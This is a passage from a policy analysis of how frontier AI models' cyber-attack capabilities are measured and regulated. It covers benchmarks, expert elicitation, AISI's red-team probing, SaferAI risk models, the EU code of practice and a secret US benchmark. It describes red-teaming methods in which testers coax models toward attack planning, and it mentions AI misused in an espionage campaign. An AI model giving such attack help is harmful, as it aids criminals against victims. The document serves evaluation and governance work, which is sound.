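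Without a threshold, Anthropic could act as soon as it was worried, and did not have to argue about whether two operating systems count as "many". But outsiders could not have predicted what would trigger a restriction, or checked afterwards whether Anthropic had applied the same standard to its next model. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.6 Sol had similar average scores on CyScenarioBench, 29.2% and 27%, but Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview, while OpenAI rated GPT-5.6 Sol High and released it with safeguards. The different decisions show how much depended on judgment, although one benchmark can't prove that either company was wrong.

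### What Epoch AI could confirm

Opinions on Mythos Preview varied. IAPS's *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape* urged policymakers to treat the model and the trend behind it as a national security risk requiring urgent action. Marcus's *What should we take from Anthropic's (possibly) terrifying new report on Mythos?* quoted a sceptic who suspected the announcement was "overhyped". The sceptic accepted some of the results, but objected that outsiders could not evaluate the model and did not know what role people had played in the discoveries.

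Two months later, the research group Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) and reached different conclusions about exploit development and vulnerability discovery. For exploit development, it combined about fifteen benchmarks into an index. On that index, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead, with an interval of 1 to 5 months.

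Some of the earlier disagreement arose because testers had used two versions of Mythos Preview. The early one was about as good as GPT-5.5, while the version Anthropic gave to its partners was considerably better. Several benchmarks in the first comparisons were also near saturation, which hid the difference until harder ones appeared.

For vulnerability discovery, Epoch AI found no unsaturated benchmark and turned to counts of reported flaws. In May 2026, 21 large organisations reported 262% more serious vulnerabilities than their 2025 baseline, or 3.62 times as many. This looks like overwhelming evidence until one considers the money. Project Glasswing came with up to $100 million in credits for using the model, and

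flaws found = spending × flaws found per dollar.

If spending on the search had tripled, the number of flaws found per dollar would have risen by only about 20%, and if spending had quadrupled, that number would have fallen by about 10%. Nobody has published the real increase in spending. The easiest flaws also tend to be found first, so the model could have improved even if the number found per dollar stayed constant.

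People who used Mythos Preview also disagreed about it. Mozilla, which makes Firefox, considered it as good as elite security researchers, though the model found no entirely new kinds of flaw. The maintainers of curl, one of the most heavily checked pieces of software in the world, had already used several AI scanners. Mythos Preview found one minor vulnerability in curl, and the lead maintainer saw no evidence that it was better than the earlier tools. This result tempers the praise, but testing a model on a program with few flaws left can't show whether it is good or excellent at finding them.

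The security start-up AISLE reported that some small open models could recognise several of the flaws Anthropic had publicised. Recognising a flaw may be much easier than finding it in a large program, so this doesn't show that small models could have done the same work. Epoch AI concludes that the advance in exploit development was clearly large. It also concludes that discovery now involves fewer false alarms and better judgment about which flaws are serious, but that any other practical advance in discovery is uncertain.

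Epoch AI could be most confident about skills that had benchmarks. Its index includes contest puzzles, exploit tests and simulated networks, but no benchmark devoted to persistence or evasion. The review is good evidence that Anthropic did not make up the jump in exploit writing, but it can't show whether Mythos Preview was equally far ahead, or ahead at all, in the skills the index leaves out.

### Probing without an answer key

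Open-ended red-teaming suits those skills best because the tester does not need to know the answer beforehand. Specialists question and challenge a model freely and follow up on whatever worries them. In his talk on AISI's early work, Ghanem described two kinds of "probing" and avoided the term "red teaming", which he thought had come to mean too many things.

In task-based probing, an expert picks a difficult cyber task and sees what it takes to get the model to solve it. AISI's rule lets the expert give the agent hints between its actions. If one small hint is enough, the model was close to succeeding alone, which a score of zero would not show. In OpenAI's browser test, experts were not allowed to share their ideas with the model. A company needs something like AISI's rule to learn how much a model helps a skilled attacker, and OpenAI's to learn what a model can do unaided.

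Open-ended probing starts from a threat instead of a task. AISI's testers would play an unsophisticated attacker, tell the model what they wanted to achieve, and ask what steps to take. A tester might say that she wanted money from the Hotel Meridian and knew little about computers. She would then press for detail wherever the answer seemed most useful to a criminal, which could include the choice of victim, the timing and the handling of the ransom. AISI also had people grade malware written by models, because that was the quickest way to learn something from programs that can work in many different ways.

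Ghanem acknowledged that a session can produce only a qualitative result, such as the feeling that an answer is "concerning enough" to justify a more rigorous test. A plan that sounds convincing in conversation may fail on the first real machine, and another tester might have asked different questions. He still thought AISI should always set aside some time for these sessions, because models improve unevenly and may acquire an ability that nobody has built a test for yet.

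### From puzzle scores to probabilities

Expert elicitation can be used to estimate what a model's test score implies about real attacks. The research organisation SaferAI tried this in a pilot study, *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (Murray, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025). The researchers asked cybersecurity specialists to imagine a criminal group that has tricked its way into a large company and now has to create and install malware. Without AI, the group would succeed 25% of the time. The specialists estimated how that probability would change if the group had a language model that could solve a particular Cybench puzzle but nothing harder.

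For each of five puzzles, the experts had seven and a half minutes to read the description and make an estimate, five minutes to discuss it and two and a half to revise it. They worked in two groups, and these were their final answers:

| Hardest puzzle the model can solve | Fastest human team | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|---|
| It Has Begun | 7 minutes | 28–29% | 25.5–30% |
| Network Tools | 42 minutes | 35–45% | 27–28% |
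| Unbreakable | 123 minutes | 32–45% | 30% |
| Just Another Pickle Jail | 244 minutes | 55–60% | 33% |
| Frog WAF | 330 minutes | 70–75% | 38% |

For the hardest puzzle, the three estimates in Group A and the two in Group B average 58%, though none of the five experts gave that figure. The groups had read the same descriptions but disagreed about what solving a contest puzzle proves, which is the main disagreement about capture-the-flag tests. Group A reasoned that many criminal gangs have limited technical skills and would gain a great deal from a model that could solve such problems. Group B thought that real malware development was messier than an isolated puzzle, and that few criminals knew how to use a model effectively.

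Agreement within a group is weaker evidence than it appears, because discussion could bring estimates closer together. On the fourth puzzle, one member of Group A first said 40%, while the other two said 55% and 60%. After five minutes of discussion, the range was 55–60%. The experts also saw the puzzles in order of difficulty, and some felt inclined to raise their estimate each time. Several comments were about what the puzzles leave out. One expert thought a model that could solve Network Tools would help find zero-days, but not overcome hurdles such as security software that detects intruders.

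The participants also asked how strong the defences were, how long the criminals had, and whether the model could solve the puzzle every time or only once. Murray and colleagues concluded that such scenarios need much more detail, and that building more capture-the-flag challenges would not settle the disagreement.

### Nine models of an attack

SaferAI's larger study followed in December 2025. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, built models of nine kinds of attack, from amateur phishing to espionage by a leading state. Each estimates

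yearly damage = attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success.

The chance of success is a product of the chances at each necessary step, which come from the ATT&CK tactics:

P(success) = P(step 1) × P(step 2 | step 1) × P(step 3 | step 2) × …

Suppose that 50 gangs each attack 10 businesses like the Hotel Meridian every year. They get in 30% of the time, then reach the important machines 50% of the time, and then lock them successfully 80% of the time. The chance of success is 0.3 × 0.5 × 0.8 = 12%. If each success costs the victim $200,000, the yearly damage is

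50 × 10 × 0.12 × $200,000 = $12 million.

Now suppose that the experts see a model's benchmark score and decide that it would double the chance of getting in and also double the number of attempts. The damage rises to

50 × 20 × 0.24 × $200,000 = $48 million.

These numbers are invented, but the study uses the same procedure. Unlike a bare score, this procedure lets a critic dispute one number, such as the 30%, and see how much the total changes.

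Nine of the 43 experts SaferAI approached worked through the model of ransomware attacks on small businesses. The model had ten uncertain quantities and five levels of AI ability, so each expert made 50 estimates. They then discussed their estimates in a workshop and made them again. For each estimate, they gave a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the true value lay between those two.

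The experts differed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers and the damage per attack, than about probabilities, partly because a probability can't exceed 100%. Multiplying the quantities compounds these differences. If two experts agree on the chance of success, but one gives estimates twice as high for each of the other three terms, that expert's total is eight times as high. Disagreement about the quantities also grew as the benchmark tasks became harder, so the experts disagreed most about the most capable models.

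Some experts also judged their own uncertainty poorly. A careful expert whose estimate is far from everyone else's should usually give a wide range. The correlation between distance from the group and width of range was 0.8 for one expert, 0.08 for another, and 0.38 on average. One expert gave a figure three times lower than the baseline without AI, and may have overlooked the baseline.

Because the process took weeks or months, SaferAI also had Claude Sonnet 4.5 simulate five experts. The simulated experts' probability estimates were within 6% of the human experts' on average. Their estimates of quantities were up to 70% lower, and the human experts' estimates of the total increase in risk were in some cases more than ten times as high as theirs. Records of real AI-assisted attacks are not precise enough to determine which group was closer.

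The study relied on expert judgment but was still subject to the streetlight effect. Murray and colleagues wanted benchmarks with fixed scoring and tasks they could rank by difficulty, which ruled out most candidates. They chose Cybench and BountyBench, which consists of 40 real flaws from bug-bounty programmes. The experts therefore had to use a model's ability to solve puzzles or exploit software to estimate how well it could deceive employees. Murray and colleagues list this as a limitation.

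Murray and colleagues sometimes left evasion out of the models or set its chance of success to 100%, because the estimates for other steps already included the risk of detection. They treated reconnaissance similarly, counting a failure there as an attack that never began. This is a fair way to avoid counting the same obstacle twice, but a better test of evasion would have no obvious place in those models, since no separate number depends on it.

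In the models of seven of the nine attacks, the AI of late 2025 had already increased the expected damage, and an AI able to solve every benchmark task would increase it considerably more. Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact numbers for decisions. Mythos Preview has since saturated Cybench, so a risk estimate based on that benchmark can't rise any further for Astra, however much better Astra is.

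### Repeatability, conflicts of interest and secrecy

Other researchers can't easily repeat OpenAI's browser test, because OpenAI has reported the flaws so that the maintainers can fix them. This does little to weaken the claim that Astra could exploit the browser, since no one else has to judge the quality of a working exploit, but it is a bigger problem for comparing models. The card gives no result for Sol on the same browser, so the test doesn't show how much OpenAI's models had improved. FrontierCyber does show this, because Irregular ran both Astra and Sol on the same set of challenges.

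Most of the people who judged these models had some connection with the companies that made them. OpenAI's experts are its employees, and OpenAI wrote the threshold, chose the tests and announced the result. It isn't clear which way this would bias them, because a dramatic rating advertises a powerful product but also delays it and invites regulation. Irregular works with OpenAI and thanked the company in its report for its commitment to testing. But it reported that no fully hardened target had been compromised, which weakens the case for a Critical rating, and OpenAI published that finding in its card.

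Secrecy is the hardest of the three problems to remove. OpenAI withholds the names and configurations of the browser and operating system, along with details of the exploits, because disclosing them could endanger people who have not yet installed a fix. This makes even small discrepancies hard to check. The announcement of 1 September says that Astra combined several flaws to take over the operating system, while the system card says that it found several and used one. An outsider can't tell which account is right, or whether the difference affects how impressive the attack was.

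Some of this secrecy can be temporary. Once users have the fixes, a company could name the products and publish the records of the attempts, including the failures. Maintainers can also give an independent opinion before then, as curl's did, without revealing how an exploit works. Neither would require releasing the model.

Murray and colleagues suggest connecting scores to consequences through tests that more closely resemble the real harm, above all trials that measure how much a model helps people. They also recommend combining methods that have independent weaknesses. By that standard, OpenAI's evidence for the zero-day condition is fairly good. Finding zero-days in current products avoids the contamination that may affect its benchmarks, and an outside company's tests help correct for possible bias among its own experts.

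ExploitBench, the browser test and FrontierCyber all examine whether a model can break a product, but none tests how long it could stay in a network while defenders were looking for it. Another exploit test would not fill that gap. For the next assessment, OpenAI could have the experts who watched Astra attack a browser defend a network against it.

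## Why regulators want cyber hazard definitions that can be tested

Expert judgment can cover skills that no benchmark measures, but a developer that relies on its own experts is largely judging itself. This is a bigger problem for governments than for the developer, because a regulator may have to tell companies in advance what counts as too dangerous, treat competitors alike, and convince a court that a company broke a rule. All of this is easier if two people who check the same model against the same definition get the same answer.

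### Rules and standards

Legal scholars have long debated a similar choice between rules, such as a ban on driving faster than 55 miles per hour, and standards, such as a ban on driving at an excessive speed. In *Rules Versus Standards* (1992), the classic economic analysis, Louis Kaplow distinguished the two by timing. Lawmakers settle what a rule requires before anybody acts, while a court settles much of what a standard requires afterwards. A threshold of 75% on a named set of hacking challenges would be a rule, whereas "meaningful uplift", the wording in Microsoft's framework, is a standard.

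A developer that knew the numeric threshold for a hazard could test a partly trained model against it and start building safeguards months before release. If the law referred only to "meaningful uplift," the developer would have to guess how a regulator would interpret that phrase. The Frontier Model Forum acknowledges that such subjective wording also makes companies harder to compare.

A numerical threshold leaves a company less room to reach the answer it wants. If the definition depends on whether a model gives attackers "meaningful" help, a developer under pressure to release the model has a reason to decide that it doesn't. Outsiders would struggle to show that the developer decided in bad faith, because honest experts might agree with it. With a number, the argument is about facts, such as which version of the model the company tested and how many attempts it allowed. An auditor can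 rerun the test, and a regulator can use the result as evidence of a breach.

Kaplow also compared costs. A rule usually costs more to write than a standard but less to apply, so it pays for itself when

extra cost of writing the rule < number of applications × saving per application.

A speed limit applies to millions of journeys, but a cyber test may apply to only a few models. If a test costs $2 million more to design than a general standard costs to write, and saves $100,000 of expert time per model, it pays for itself after 20 models. Developers may not release that many models near the threshold before the test is out of date. ExploitBench, for example, became saturated less than four months after publication. On cost alone, Kaplow's reasoning does not much favour cyber benchmarks. The better argument for them is that a standard normally relies on a neutral judge, whereas AI developers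 apply the standards in their frameworks to their own products.

An exploit-score threshold could restrict a model that does little harm in practice and miss one that is mediocre at exploits but very good at hiding, much as a speed limit catches a careful driver doing 60 on an empty road but not a reckless one doing 50 in fog. *What Should be Internationalised in AI Governance?*, a paper from the Institute for Law & AI, calls this problem "misspecification", a term from technical AI safety research. Its examples are proxy terms that regulators already use, including "frontier AI" and "compute thresholds".

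### Four kinds of threshold

The Frontier Model Forum compares four ways to draw the line. The examples here are illustrations, and the last one is invented.

| Threshold | Example | Advantage | Weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute | Training took more than 10²⁵ operations | Easiest to measure | More computing power does not always mean more risk |
| Capability | The model can find and exploit zero-days in well-protected software | Closer to risk than compute, and easier to measure than risk | Tests may miss the skills most closely linked to harm |
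| Outcome | The model can take over a well-protected company network by itself | Refers directly to a real harm | Realistic scenarios are hard to define and test |
| Risk | The model adds one percentage point to the yearly chance of a $1 billion attack | Refers to the quantity that matters | Nobody can estimate it reliably |

A number makes a definition testable only if people can measure the quantity it refers to. Applying the risk threshold would take at least as much judgment as applying "meaningful uplift", even though the threshold contains a number. In SaferAI's pilot study, for example, two groups of specialists disagreed widely about the chance that the same hypothetical attack would succeed.

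The Forum suggests that developers first use computing power to identify the models worth examining, then run benchmarks to see whether a new model is materially more capable than a reference model. The EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, has a similar first filter. It presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations has high-impact capabilities, but lets the developer argue that the model still poses no systemic risk, the Act's term for large-scale harm from the most capable models.

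### The EU's code of practice

Developers of models with systemic risk must assess and reduce that risk, and a code the EU published in July 2025 describes one way to do it. The independent experts who led the drafting call it a voluntary tool in a statement reproduced in *AI Act Documents*. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, considered the code's safety chapter the clearest account so far of how the EU expects developers to test their models.

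*Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) lists cyber offence among four risks that every signatory must assess. It defines cyber offence as "risks from enabling large-scale sophisticated cyber-attacks, including on critical systems". Under this definition, a model can contribute by making attacks much easier to carry out or much more damaging, for example through automated vulnerability discovery, exploit generation, operational use or attack scaling.

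The first two examples are the skills that existing benchmarks measure best. "Operational use" is broad enough to include persistence and evasion, but a developer could read it more narrowly. The chapter separately lists long-term planning and evading human oversight as capabilities that can create systemic risk, but it doesn't connect either to cyber attacks. Like several company thresholds, the definition also depends on a vague qualifier, "significantly".

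For each of the four risks, a signatory must then define tiers by what a model can do, and the tiers must be "measurable". A signatory may use other criteria for less familiar risks if tiers are unsuitable, but not for cyber offence. At least one tier must be above the model's current level, and the signatory must estimate when it will have a model that exceeds the highest tier it has already reached. It must also leave a safety margin for tests that underestimate the model and for improvements after the assessment.

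The regulator insists on testable definitions, but each developer writes its own tiers. One company could use a score on hacking puzzles, and another could use a trial that measures how much its model helps novices. The European Commission's AI Office, which supervises these developers, could check whether each company kept its own promise but could not easily tell which company's model was more dangerous. A company might also choose a lenient tier, although it has to justify the choice.

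The code requires signatories to include open-ended testing in their evaluations, to find unexpected behaviour and the limits of the model's abilities. Samwald and colleagues also list benchmarks, red-teaming, simulations and trials with human participants as possible methods. The tests must be reproducible and valid outside the laboratory, and testers must elicit at least as much capability from the model as realistic attackers could. A test of persistence or evasion would fit these requirements well, but no clause specifically requires one.

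Several of the code's provisions make outside audit easier. A developer must explain to the AI Office how it scored each relevant evaluation and supply at least five random samples of the model's inputs and outputs. It must also normally engage qualified outside evaluators. The code suggests that most evaluations need at least 20 working days.

A developer can skip the outside evaluators if its model is "similarly safe or safer" than one already judged acceptable. The new model's scores on relevant benchmarks must be no higher than the old model's, apart from negligible differences. The developer also must not foresee a materially different way for the new model to cause harm, or know of any other reason to think it riskier. The score comparison fails when a benchmark is saturated. Claude Mythos Preview has saturated Cybench, for example, so no later model can score higher, however dangerous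 it is. Samwald and colleagues require state-of-the-art benchmarks, which ought to exclude saturated ones, but developers would have to keep replacing benchmarks as models saturate them.

### Enforcement by December 2026

The AI Office gained its enforcement powers on 2 August 2026. It can now evaluate models, restrict access to them and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026). Its evaluation unit had 36 staff shortly before that date, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026), and those staff cover much more than hacking.

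The office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, with additional questions for developers of models with systemic risk. In *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, published on 2 December, Mätzler interprets the requests as a move away from the previous year's cooperative supervision. The office also opened channels for complaints and whistleblowers and appointed a lead scientific adviser to support model testing.

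A request for information does not establish a breach, and the office can investigate only what it hears about. In *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, an article from the Chinese business outlet Yicai, 高 (2026) reports that Brando Benifei, who led the European Parliament's work on the AI Act, complained that the EU had learned of the Hugging Face break-in from a company's blog post. The office needed prompt incident reporting, which is also part of the code, because a measurable tier for exploit writing would not have alerted it to the break-in.

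### The secret American benchmark

President Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), gave several US agencies 60 days to develop a "classified benchmarking process" for advanced cyber capabilities. The agencies also had to set the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which conducts electronic espionage and protects government systems, decides which models meet that threshold.

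The order also called for a voluntary framework under which developers could give the government up to 30 days' access to a covered model before releasing it to other trusted partners. The order does not authorise compulsory licensing.

The order names no cyber tests and doesn't specify whether the NSA should use contest puzzles, known vulnerabilities, simulated networks or human experts. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (July 2026) points out that the order also leaves "covered frontier model" undefined.

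The White House announced on 3 August that it had met the deadline, but it did not publish the framework. Conner (2026) noted in *The Many Open Questions* that the administration had still not released it by 13 October. The official statement in Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) covers the voluntary framework but does not mention whether the benchmark was ready. The order makes the benchmark and the threshold secret, and officials share details with developers "as appropriate". Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether the American tests resemble Cybench or Zero Energy, or whether they measure hiding.

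Some of this secrecy is reasonable. Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models* (2026) suggests that detailed public tests could help malicious groups evaluate or improve their systems. Secret tasks are also less likely to end up in training data. But keeping a numerical threshold secret removes much of its benefit. A developer that does not know the threshold gets little notice that a model will cross it, and neither its competitors nor the public can check whether the NSA treats companies alike.

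Forlini (2026), in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*, reports that Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations objected to "secret, voluntary rules" for such important technology. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects more specifically that the NSA director both sets the standard and decides who meets it, with nobody outside to catch mistakes. It proposes that federally funded research centres with security clearances check the process, while the agencies keep the final decision. This would restore a good deal of outside auditing without publishing any tests, but it would take extra time and money.

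The government began restricting models before the framework was finished. In June, the Commerce Department applied export controls to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, which took them off the market. Two weeks later, OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, published by the Center for American Progress, a think tank critical of the administration, concludes that companies cannot treat such requests as voluntary. It says that restricting Mythos may have been legitimate, but warns that a president could use unpublished criteria to favour one company over another.

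The NSA's influence seems to have grown since then. VandeHei (2026) reported on 6 December in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* that the administration had rejected or pulled back several unreleased models, and compared the process to a secret regulatory regime. If those decisions followed test scores, the scores may have made them more consistent, but companies and the public have no way to know.

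### A 75% line for OpenAI

If a simple public rule had defined OpenAI's High threshold solely as a score of 75% on its professional hacking challenges, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, which scored 76%, would have crossed it in November 2025. That was about three months before OpenAI first treated a model as High.

It would have crossed the 75% threshold only narrowly. If the set had 100 challenges, a model with a true success rate of 76% would score below 75% on more than a third of equally hard sets. A legal rule would also have to specify the challenges, the number of attempts at each one and the supporting software. Otherwise, a developer that wanted to stay below 75% could allow four attempts instead of twelve and report the result honestly.

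A High rating would probably have overstated what GPT-5.1-Codex-Max could do. The model failed all of Irregular's hard challenges, and its successor, GPT-5.2-Codex, which would also have crossed the line, was too inconsistent for OpenAI to rate it High. But this conclusion depends partly on how OpenAI interpreted High. In September 2025, Anthropic had already discovered that a skilled group was using its model to do most of the hands-on work in an espionage campaign. A definition that gave more weight to such help might have justified an earlier High rating.

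As an early warning, the line would have been useful. Three months is enough time to improve monitoring and decide which security professionals should get full access. Suppose that applying the safeguards early cost $5 million, and would prevent $200 million of expected damage if the model really was High. Applying them would be worthwhile if the chance of that was above

$5 million / $200 million = 2.5%.

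The 2.5% depends on invented figures, and the $5 million would have to include the cost to defenders who lost access to a useful tool. Frequent false alarms could also lead a company to ignore the threshold. Still, if the harm is large and the safeguards are fairly cheap, a sensible threshold will often flag models that turn out not to be dangerous.

OpenAI reacted to the actual score in much this way, preparing for a High model without declaring that it had one. The 75% line would have changed the rating more than it changed the preparations. Its main advantage would have been to require the preparations instead of leaving them up to OpenAI.

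A lower threshold might not have given more time. GPT-5 scored 27% in August, so GPT-5.1-Codex-Max would have been the first of the two models to reach any threshold from 28% to 76%. More frequent testing during development might have helped more.

### Scores that trigger a review

A combined system would use the score to start a review and let people decide the rating. The EU code comes fairly close to this. It requires developers to run light, often automated tests at chosen points in a model's development, and to broaden their assessment if those tests, later monitoring or a serious incident give reason for concern. Whatever the earlier results, they must also complete a full assessment, including open-ended testing, before release. This matters because a trigger based on exploit scores would miss a model that is dangerous in other ways.

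Suppose that three in four dangerous models are unusually good at writing exploits and the fourth is mainly good at hiding. If an exploit test flags 90% of the first kind and 20% of the second, it catches

0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.2 = 72.5%

of the dangerous models. If reviewers also examined a random third of the models that the test had not flagged, and recognised every dangerous one among them, the total would rise to about 82%. Real reviewers would miss some, but they would at least be looking for skills that the test omits. OpenAI's framework does not guarantee such a backstop when the automated scores stay low.

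Leaving the decision to people brings back the risk that a developer will explain away every high score. A partial remedy would be to adapt the AI Act's approach to computing power and presume that a high-scoring model is dangerous unless the developer rebuts this with evidence. Under such a rule, OpenAI could have cited Irregular's results in November 2025 and might well have succeeded, but a regulator would have seen the argument and could have asked for more evidence. A low score should not create a presumption of safety, since a model that fails an exploit test may still be good at hiding or planning.

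Experts should also be able to restrict a model when no test score has passed a threshold, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview. A company that restricts its own model without good reason mostly harms itself and some of its customers, but a government that restricts a company's model can harm a competitor of a company it favours. The government should therefore have to give reasons that a court or an outside assessor with security clearance can examine.

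Keeping the tests current is the hardest part to write into law. Samwald and colleagues require signatories to review their frameworks at least every 12 months, and sooner if something important changes. At the rate AISI estimated in February 2026, the length of cyber tasks that models can complete would grow almost sixfold between annual reviews. Regulators might do better to replace a test once the best models score above, say, 80%.

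The threshold would have to change with the test. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 78.5% on the original ExploitBench and 5.5% on OpenAI's newer version, so it would have exceeded a 75% threshold on the first and fallen far below it on the second. Regulators could run several models on both tests before retiring the old one, but someone would still have to choose the new threshold. Even a strict numerical rule needs regular expert judgment, though the experts can set the threshold before they know which company's model will score near it.

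A regulator could publish the skills it tests, the conditions and the consequences of a high score, and keep only the tasks in new tests secret. AISI published the design and results of Zero Energy without explaining how to repeat the attacks. In July, NIST launched a platform that grades models in selected areas on data that only NIST provides (Kelley, 2026, *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform*). A similar arrangement could work for hacking tests.

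The main obstacle is probably the work involved. The Zero Energy test took five months to build, and a regulator with a few dozen staff could not produce several tests like it each year. It would need a much larger budget or would have to use tests that developers had paid for.
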